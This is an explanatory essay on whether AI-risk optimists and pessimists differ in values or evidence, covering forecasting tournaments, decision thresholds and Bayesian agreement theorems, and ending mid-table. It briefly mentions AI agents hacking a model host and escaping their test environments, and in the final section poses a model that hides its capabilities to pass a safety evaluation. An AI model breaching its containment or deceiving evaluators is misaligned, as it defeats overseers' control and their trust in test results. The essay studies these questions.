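# Do AI risk optimists and pessimists differ in values or in evidence? Tests and results

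## Two explanations of the disagreement and what each predicts

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many of them sum up their view in one probability, called p(doom), and their estimates vary widely. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview that the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).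 A panel of AI experts falls between them, with a median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute 2026, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*).

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Christiano was talking about loss of control, LeCun about extinction, and the panel about an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Sources can also describe the same person's estimate differently. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute presents his 25% as a chance of human extinction.

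People still disagree when they use a common definition. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put the same question to 22 people in an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents help to design and carry out. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, more than 160 times the skeptical group's 0.12%. These figures show how far apart informed people can be on a single question, but not how opinion is distributed, because the organisers picked participants who disagreed.

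One obvious explanation is that the two sides have different evidence, or read the same evidence differently, and so arrive at different credences, meaning how probable they think a claim is, from 0 to 100%. The other is that they have different values, meaning what they want or think important, including how bad they judge each kind of error to be.

What anyone can do about the dispute depends on which explanation is right. Koçak, Puranam and Truong point out in *Why They Disagree* (2026) that people can settle a disagreement over beliefs with a critical test, one over present facts by collecting data, and one over definitions by translating between them. If a disagreement comes from values, more information probably won't bring the parties together, which leaves bargaining or a partial political settlement.

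### Different evidence, or different readings of it

One event from 2026 illustrates both halves of the evidence explanation. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he missed some of the incident's more disturbing aspects because he had not at first read about it in any detail. An hour of reading removes this kind of difference in information.

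LeCun knew about the incident but concluded little from it. He told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked them to do, and that the isolated test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". On that reading, the hack is evidence of bad engineering, which engineers can fix. Someone who already expects capable AI systems to escape human control can see the same hack as an early example. More facts about the incident might narrow this disagreement, but they would first have to agree on what the facts are evidence of.

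Disagreement is evidence-driven when optimists and pessimists have different information or interpret the same information differently. Any disagreement that would remain if they had the same evidence and interpreted it the same way is value-driven.

### Same credences, different thresholds

The values explanation takes two very different forms. In the threshold form, people agree on how likely a catastrophe is but disagree on how likely it must be to justify action.

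A short calculation makes this exact. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of an action that would prevent it, such as a pause in AI development. Anyone who acts pays C whether or not the catastrophe was coming. Anyone who does nothing loses L with probability p, an expected loss of p × L. Acting is the better bet when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

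The ratio C/L is the decision threshold, the credence above which a person thinks the action worth taking. The rule is old in weather forecasting, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather prediction, traces it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). It is useful there because one forecast can serve many users, some of whom will act on a small chance of a storm while others wait until a storm is nearly certain. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to checking an answer before release. If the chance of a fault is 30%, a check is worth making if it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

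Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still disagree about a long pause, even if they have read all the same research on AI safety. Suppose one thinks the pause would do a hundredth as much harm as the catastrophe. That person favors a pause when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and so supports it. If the other thinks the pause would do a tenth as much harm, their threshold is 10%, and they oppose it.

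Values enter mainly through L. Gowers estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. A person who also counts future generations has a much larger L and so a much lower threshold. Patience has a similar effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who can give up some of society's consumption to remove an extinction risk. The planner will give up less consumption if they discount the future more heavily. A patient planner will give up a substantial share even in a version of the model where the long-run risk looks almost negligible.

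The threshold depends on facts as well as values, which complicates every attempt to test for it. The simple rule assumes that the action removes the whole risk. If a pause would remove only a fraction r of it, the threshold rises to C/(r × L). For the supporter in the example above, if a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and the supporter would oppose the pause. Whether a pause would work (whether other countries would join it, for example) is a factual question, and so is much of C.

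Nobody can measure C and L for an existential catastrophe with any confidence either. For public policy in general, *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) suggests getting around this problem by trying every ratio of the two costs from 0.01 to 0.99 and reporting the highest one at which the policy still does better than inaction. A survey on AI could adapt this approach by asking people directly what probability of catastrophe would lead them to support a pause.

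Richard Rudner made the philosophical version of the threshold argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He observed that no amount of evidence completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly want far more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Philosophers now call Rudner's argument the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting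 a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

One objection to Rudner's argument is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. If that is right, credences can be separated from thresholds, and a survey that asks only for probabilities will measure beliefs but not values. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also takes a judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient. Philosophers still dispute whether this reply succeeds, but it has some force for AI risk because nobody calculates these probabilities from data. Someone who thinks complacency is the worse mistake might reasonably settle on 10%, while someone more afraid of false alarms might settle on 3% after looking at the same considerations.

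The threshold form can explain why people who agree on 5% disagree about a pause, but it cannot explain why one group says 20% and another 0.12% unless people's thresholds also affect the numbers they report.

### Values that shape the credences themselves

The other form of the values explanation, the motivated form, can. In this form, people's values influence what they believe, either because they judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence (motivated reasoning) or because they avoid looking for unwelcome evidence (selective search). Rudner mentioned something close to this, the complaint that every scientist is a "mass of predilections", and set it aside as a weak argument. Good scientists try to reduce that kind of bias, whereas choosing a threshold is part of their job.

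Gowers gives a frank first-person account of selective search. Part of Gowers had resisted thinking about extinction risk, for fear of what it would demand. Believing in a 30% chance of extinction within five years would mean either making a big effort to reduce it or being unable to look a small grandson in the face. Gowers had earlier avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people said that nobody could read it and go on eating meat, and put off the best-known book arguing that AI will kill everyone for the same reason. Gowers eventually read that book in less than 24 hours and found it better than expected. This is only one person's report, but it is more credible because it is unflattering to the person giving it, and people can avoid evidence in this way without acting in bad faith.

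Optimists also accuse pessimists of bias. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning that of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has given much attention to AI risk. An opponent's remark is poor evidence about anyone's motives, but it does show that each camp has a ready explanation for the other's credences that doesn't involve evidence.

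A person's public p(doom) may also differ from what they believe. Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make predictions to start a conversation, win attention or build a reputation, and that some predictions are not attempts to foresee the future at all. Differences in values could therefore push public numbers further apart than private beliefs.

The motivated form is a hybrid of the two explanations. At any given moment, the two people differ in their evidence or in how they read it, so a questionnaire about their reasons would show disputes about facts and mechanisms. Those differences are themselves caused by the people's values.

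### Why nobody can settle it by scoring the forecasts

If one side reads the evidence better, the natural test is to see whose forecasts come true. Superforecasters are generalists who earned their name this way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the term for people who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or were highly accurate on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Their accuracy persisted over several years of geopolitical questions, but most of those questions resolved soon after the forecasts were made. There is little evidence about whether the skill carries over to AI or to horizons of many decades.

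Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until 2100. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account was to pin down the claim, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that when the prediction is that everyone dies, waiting is not a fully satisfactory test.

Waiting would also provide only weak evidence if the century ended without a catastrophe. Someone who had put the risk at 20% gave that outcome a probability of 80%, and someone who had put it at 0.12% gave it 99.88%, so it would favour the skeptic by about 1.25 to 1. A single coin toss that lands heads is stronger evidence, favouring a two-headed coin over a fair one by 2 to 1.

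Researchers have looked for substitutes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes plans to check whether participants in a 2022 tournament who were accurate about 2024 were also accurate about 2030 and 2050, and whether skill at predicting other participants' forecasts is an early sign of reliability. Researchers can also ask about smaller disasters, which people can observe and count. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts of AI-related harm at many levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These methods may eventually show who forecasts AI well in the short run, but the two sides could still disagree about how well that accuracy carries over to forecasts of extinction.

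### Four signatures

Researchers have no score to consult, so they have to study patterns in the disagreement. A signature is an observable pattern that one explanation predicts and another does not, or predicts less strongly. Four signatures recur in studies of AI risk.

The simplest test is to have the two sides share what they know and see whether their credences move closer. Another is to compare the policies that people with equal credences want. If those policies are very different, something other than the probability of catastrophe is affecting their preferences. Researchers can also measure values directly, for example by asking how much future generations matter, and check whether the answers correlate with credences or with policy preferences.

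The remaining signature, agreement in conditional forecasts, takes more explaining. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Imagine two people who accept both figures and, for simplicity, consider only those two scenarios. One thinks rapid progress 80% likely and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts are

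0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

They disagree by a factor of more than two about catastrophe, but only because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. A few years of watching AI progress would remove that disagreement. However, anyone who accepts the two conditional figures must put the risk between 2% and 10%, so a gap as wide as 0.12% against 20% also requires disagreement about how likely catastrophe is *given* rapid or slow progress.

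The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Signature | Evidence explanation | Values explanation: threshold form | Values explanation: motivated form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence after people share evidence | Credences move closer, and policy preferences follow | Credences are close from the start; policy preferences stay apart | Credences move little, because people discount unwelcome evidence |
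| Agreement in conditional forecasts | Yes, once the condition settles the fact in dispute | Yes, under any condition | No; the gap reappears under most conditions |
| Probability estimates and policy preferences coming apart | Seldom; people with equal credences want similar policies | Often; people with equal credences want different policies | Seldom; the same values push both in one direction |
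| Correlation with value measures | Weak, among people with the same information | Strong for policy preferences, weak for credences | Strong for credences |

The two forms of the values explanation make opposite predictions in most rows, so the claim that the disagreement "comes down to values" is too vague to test. The motivated form and the evidence explanation make the same prediction about policy preferences, so a study that measures only those preferences cannot distinguish between them.

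None of these patterns would be decisive by itself. If two groups share their evidence for months and barely change their views, the cause could be motivated reasoning, but it could also be different standards for good evidence or different starting credences, which can keep people apart without any irrationality. Convergence is ambiguous too, since people sometimes give way out of politeness. Continued disagreement in conditional forecasts might reflect bias, or the condition might have left out the fact the two sides dispute. A person who puts the risk at 20% and still opposes a pause may think the pause would fail.

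Correlations are the easiest results to misread, because several explanations can fit the same one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be unconcerned because they haven't seen the arguments, as the evidence explanation predicts, and would worry more if they had. But their attitudes could also explain why they are unfamiliar with the field. People who were never worried have little reason to read about AI safety, and people who would rather not worry have, like Gowers, a reason to avoid it.

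The direction of causation is just as uncertain for values. Gowers cut down on meat because of climate change, and only afterwards came to care more about animal welfare. Someone who becomes convinced that AI threatens everyone's descendants may likewise start to care more about future generations. A survey taken later would find both the concern and the high credence in the threat.

The signatures are more informative in combination. If people with the same information still don't converge, and their credences correlate with their values, the evidence explanation becomes doubtful. If they don't converge and their values don't predict their credences, the disagreement more likely comes from different starting credences or standards of evidence.

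## The 2022 existential risk tournament: did sharing arguments bring forecasts together?

If optimists and pessimists disagree because each side knows things the other doesn't, months of discussion should bring their forecasts closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

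Neither group is representative of a wider population. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, calls the experts a convenience sample in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The most worried experts may have been too busy with their work to sign up, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A gap between the groups could therefore come from an outlook shared within a group as easily as from knowledge.

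### Four stages and three kinds of reward

Participants first wrote down their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the final stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words.

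Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The organisers spent about six months on definitions like these, so the participants were answering the same question, unlike Christiano and LeCun.

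To reward persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. They also set money aside for accuracy bonuses on short-run questions in 2024 and 2030. These bonuses were based on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe.

The organisers couldn't pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each participant predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more for coming closer. The idea is that if the other forecasters are sensible, a good way to predict their answers is to work out the right one. Karger told 80,000 Hours that an earlier experiment had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that did resolve. People paid for predicting superforecasters were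 about as accurate as people paid for accuracy itself, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive.

The tournament's best-known numbers, however, are the participants' own long-run beliefs, which were not paid for accuracy. Participants could win money by persuading others, and keeping a view about 2100 that the debate had undermined did not reduce their winnings.

### How far the forecasts moved

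Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives these final medians:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts initially put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. The ratio matters more for a decision based on expected loss, which is still about eight times as large under the experts' forecast. All of the narrowing came from the experts becoming less worried, since the superforecasters also lowered their forecast slightly.

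Even that narrowing is uncertain. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent, which they are not, because the forecasters spent months arguing on the same teams. News about AI safety during the tournament might also have reassured the experts. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a group as small as the AI experts, the median can fall because some of the more worried members leave. Karger thinks most of those who left would not have changed their minds much, but concedes that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief.

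Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. This seems right because, although the gap halved, there are many reasons to doubt that result.

### Agreement about AI, disagreement about what it will do

The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, but the two groups had fairly similar expectations of the technology. The organisers defined advanced AI by a long list of capabilities, and the median expert expected it in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060. Experts thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, superforecasters by 2050. The organisers also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-run questions on which their medians differed much. The Forecasting Research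 Institute later scored 38 near-term questions for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about AI's effects on the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%.

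A survey after the tournament allows a rough check on the conditional-forecast signature. It asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply do any work a human can, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had put AI extinction at 0.225% without that assumption and gave 1% with it. The experts went from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI therefore narrowed the gap between the groups only from ninefold to sixfold. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had and only 23 experts answered this question. Still, if the groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI will arrive, the gap should have shrunk much more.

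The same survey asked people how they would divide extra resources among the risks. Hadshar found that both groups gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers, even though one group considered extinction eight times as likely as the other did. The question fixed the total, so it measured only how people ranked the risks, and superforecasters also considered AI the most likely cause of extinction among those in the tournament. The shared preference is therefore consistent with each group's forecasts, and it doesn't show whether the groups would agree on other policies, such as a pause in AI development.

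### Is there a general disposition behind the estimates?

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowing a lot about neural networks should have little effect on a forecast of nuclear war, so something broader than evidence about AI may explain the pattern. Karger suggested to 80,000 Hours that it could be an underlying belief about how fragile or resilient the world is.

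Such a belief is a credence, though people might hold it because of their temperament. Karger accepts that some participants may be too gloomy and others too cheerful, and sees no way to tell this apart from the risks really being linked. AI itself could well link them. Someone who expects AI to help people make pathogens has a good reason to raise both estimates, even if they aren't gloomy.

Another possibility is that some people use bigger numbers than others when they mean "unlikely". The organisers surveyed several hundred members of the public, who put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the same people were shown a list of rare events with their true probabilities, the median estimate fell to one in 30 million. Some of them seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, so the second figure isn't necessarily closer to what they believed. But an answer that changes this much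 when the question changes is a poor measure of what anyone believes. As of Karger's interview in 2024, nobody had repeated the experiment on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and might change their answers less.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, so a habit of using big numbers can't fully explain their disagreement on other risks. People can calculate a rate for natural disasters from a long record. If a general disposition affects the estimates, it seems to do so mainly for risks with no past cases to count.

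Across all the risks, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. If people who predict other forecasters well also tend to judge the distant future well, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers and to suspect that high estimates come partly from a general tendency to overrate danger.

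That condition is far from certain, and the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting each other, while the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come from familiarity with one another.

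An even simpler explanation is that people often start from their own views when they guess what others think. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so a person with a low estimate could predict them well without any special insight. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This suggests that worried participants thought their view was more widely shared than it was, which doesn't mean they were wrong about AI.

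### Did the participants engage with the arguments?

Some participants objected that the tournament didn't allow proper consideration of the arguments about AI. People had to cover nuclear war, disease, climate and AI at once, and many had thought little about AI risk before. In the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting over a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. This participant had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another doubted ever having changed their mind in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart, and had wanted to set up calls instead. If these experiences were typical, the forecasts stayed apart because participants never really exchanged evidence.

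Karger replied to 80,000 Hours that anyone can make this complaint about any study of experts, and that the tournament engaged its participants more than earlier studies of these risks had. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two 10-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

The first half of this reply is weak, because participants may have engaged more than those in earlier studies and still not engaged enough. The organisers have better evidence in the fact that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, since they should have moved most if the problem was lack of effort. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which covered only AI, people also spent far longer on the subject and still hardly converged. The objection does weaken the result for the less active participants. Karger now thinks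 the tournament should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

### A talk that did change minds

In March 2026, a Harvard audience changed its views on AI risk in about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, gave a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him on stage and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

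The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
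|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This looks like the evidence explanation at work. People who hadn't heard the arguments heard them and moved, while people who knew them already had nothing to update on. (The fall among experts is two people, so it shows very little.)

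But if hearing the arguments is what makes people worried, the newcomers should have started with lower risk estimates than the experts and then caught up. Instead, the two groups gave similar estimates before the event, and the discussion left the newcomers' estimates higher than the experts'.

Self-selection probably explains why attendees started with similar estimates regardless of how much they had read. People who attend a talk with that title are likely to be worried already. Their median estimate before the talk was about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, which asked a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Such an audience may be unusually ready to accept the case for danger, so its response is a poor guide to how skeptics would respond to the same talk.

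The other weakness is that only one speaker made a case. Kestin raised objections, such as the possibility that systems trained on human writing will understand human values better, but nobody was on stage to argue that the risk is low. An equally good optimist might have lowered the newcomers' estimates by as much. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing the talk, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody polled the audience again a month later. After this one evening, the newcomers' confidence in their own estimates had risen more than anyone else's.

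The tournament's superforecasters also heard the case for danger, but they heard it alongside replies over several months, and their median forecast for extinction fell slightly. So new arguments can sway people who have heard few of them before, at least when the arguments mostly support one side.

### What a failure to converge can show

The tournament counts against the most hopeful version of the evidence explanation, that each side lacks a few facts the other could supply over a summer. The threshold form of the values explanation can't account for the gap either, because the groups were already far apart in the first stage, when everyone forecast alone.

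Karger and colleagues lean towards an explanation closer to motivated reasoning. They find the lack of movement in forecasts puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if participants looked for support for what they already believed when there was little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where forecasts could soon be checked.

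Honest forecasters could also produce this pattern, though. As Karger told 80,000 Hours, the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line, so people with very different forecasts for the century can agree about the next two years. Even if participants did look for confirmation of their views, their values may not have been the reason, because people also defend views they have published or simply already hold.

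Karger described an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the main risks to humanity. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion, not evidence. They argued back and forth without reaching agreement. Both knew what Ord had written but disagreed about whether it should count as evidence.

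## How people with the same values and evidence can rationally stay apart

The tournament's participants argued for months and were still far apart at the end. This doesn't show that they had different values, because people with the same values and evidence might also have failed to agree.

Economists, statisticians and philosophers study this question with an idealised reasoner, the Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a prior, meaning a credence held before a given piece of evidence arrives. When the evidence comes in, the Bayesian asks how probable it would be if the claim were true and how probable if the claim were false. These two probabilities are the likelihoods, and the rule for updating is

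new odds = old odds × (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false).

Bayes' rule doesn't depend on what the reasoner wants. So if two Bayesians can look at the same evidence for years and still disagree, lasting disagreement doesn't prove that people have different values or that one of them is unreasonable.

### When ideal reasoners must agree

The best support for this inference is a theorem about two Bayesians with the same prior. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if their current credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. Credences are common knowledge when each person knows both of them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their credences and trust each other meet this condition, even if they never discuss their evidence.

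For the proof, call the two people Nora and Ben, and let S be the set of all situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Nora's private information divides S into parts that don't overlap, and she knows which part she is in. Suppose it is common knowledge that her credence in the claim is 70%. Then her credence must be 70% in every part of S, since otherwise their common knowledge would leave open another credence. If the claim has a probability of 70% in every part of S, it has a probability of 70% in S as a whole. Ben's information may divide S differently, but by the same argument his credence also equals the claim's probability in S as a whole. Since they share a prior, that probability is the same for both, so Ben's credence must be 70% too. With different priors, they could calculate different probabilities for the claim in S, and this last step would fail.

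Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Each can work out from the other's estimate what the other saw, so both move to 1/2. This is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads in four tosses also leads to 2/3, so neither can tell from the other's estimate how much evidence it is based on, and each may reasonably give their own tosses more weight for a while.

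*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 1982) showed that two people with a common prior will eventually reach the same credence just by telling each other their credences in turn, provided each could have learned only finitely many things. A card game based on another of Aumann's examples shows how. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is the 1 or the 4. Nora learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose it is the 1. Nora says 1/2. Ben, who has ruled out the 4, says 1/3. Nora says 1/2 again. If her card had been high, she would have worked out from Ben's answer that it was the 3 and said 0. Ben can therefore infer that the card is low, and he moves to 1/2.

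Two people can be making progress toward agreement even while their estimates stay the same. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last round and then agree. People can also agree without having pooled what they know. If Nora and Ben each see a different one of two fair coins and tell each other only how likely they think the coins are to match, both will say 50% forever, although together they know the answer. Such cases are rare, and two ideal reasoners almost always need just one exchange to reach the credence they would have reached by sharing all their information.

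By that standard, several months was ample time, so the tournament's participants must have violated at least one of the theorem's assumptions. Different values are one possible reason, but they may also have had different priors or doubted that the other side was reasoning well.

### What shared experience guarantees

Even if people start with different priors, enough evidence should make those differences irrelevant. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this in 1962. In their theorem, two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, which eventually settles every question they care about. If their priors meet one condition, each is certain that their forecasts will become arbitrarily close.

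The condition for two people to expect their opinions to merge is called absolute continuity. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes it as agreement on which events are possible. If Ben rules out everything that Nora has ruled out, he can expect their opinions to merge. For Nora to expect this too, she must also rule out everything that Ben has ruled out.

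Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that this condition assumes a great deal of agreement from the outset, not just an absence of dogmatism. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with an endless series of coin tosses, even an open-minded person may have to give some of them a probability of zero, and no principle of rationality requires two people to choose the same ones. Nielsen and Stewart also proved that when the condition holds only in part, two people will, with probability one, eventually either agree or end up as far apart as two people can be. Suppose Nora is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben thinks it 90% likely to be fair and 10% likely to be biased, landing heads 60% of the time. Ben should then expect a 90% chance that they will come to agree and a 10% chance that they won't, because he will be convinced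 of the bias while she puts thousands of extra heads down to luck.

The guarantee that opinions will eventually merge is of little use on the question of extinction by 2100, even to people who rule nothing out, because it sets no limit on how long that takes.

### Different priors

Suppose Ben and Nora agree on what every piece of evidence means but start with different probabilities of an existential catastrophe, 20% for Ben and 0.12% for Nora, the figures that the two sides of the adversarial collaboration gave. Ben's odds are 1 to 4 and Nora's are about 1 to 830. Each new finding multiplies both odds by the same number, so his remain about 208 times hers no matter how much they learn. A finding that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe would take Ben to 71% and Nora to 1.2%, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 70, although neither has misread the evidence.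 To reach 55%, Nora would need evidence about a thousand times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

Whether rational people can have such different priors is an old dispute. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) calls the common prior "one of the cornerstones of modern economic analysis". If Harsanyi was right, a gap that remains after people share all their information means that somebody has made a mistake.

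Aumann saw that the theorem could count against this doctrine. People who respect each other's opinions do disagree, often strongly, which they couldn't knowingly do if they were Bayesians with a common prior. But he didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested one such error in conversation: people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. So in 1976, the main alternative to different priors was already very close to motivated reasoning.

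The usual defence of common priors is that long experience creates them. This relies on merging results like Blackwell and Dubins's, so it holds only when their condition is met. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also find the assumption of identical priors problematic, and observe that decision-makers often still disagree about a project after they have been thoroughly briefed and had a chance to deliberate together. Common priors are especially hard to defend for AI risk, because forecasters can start from very different comparisons and have no record of past catastrophes to correct them.

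### One clean evaluation, two readings

People can also start from the same credence and move apart. Nora and Ben both think it 30% likely that a new AI model is dangerous. An evaluation then finds nothing wrong with it. Nora thinks a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time. Ben thinks it would hide what it can do and pass 95% of the time. Both think a safe model would pass 90% of the time. After the clean result, Nora's credence that the model is dangerous is

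(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 9%,

and Ben's is

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915, or about 31%.

The same formula gives their credences if the evaluation had found a problem:

| | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model passes | Credence in danger after a pass | Credence in danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
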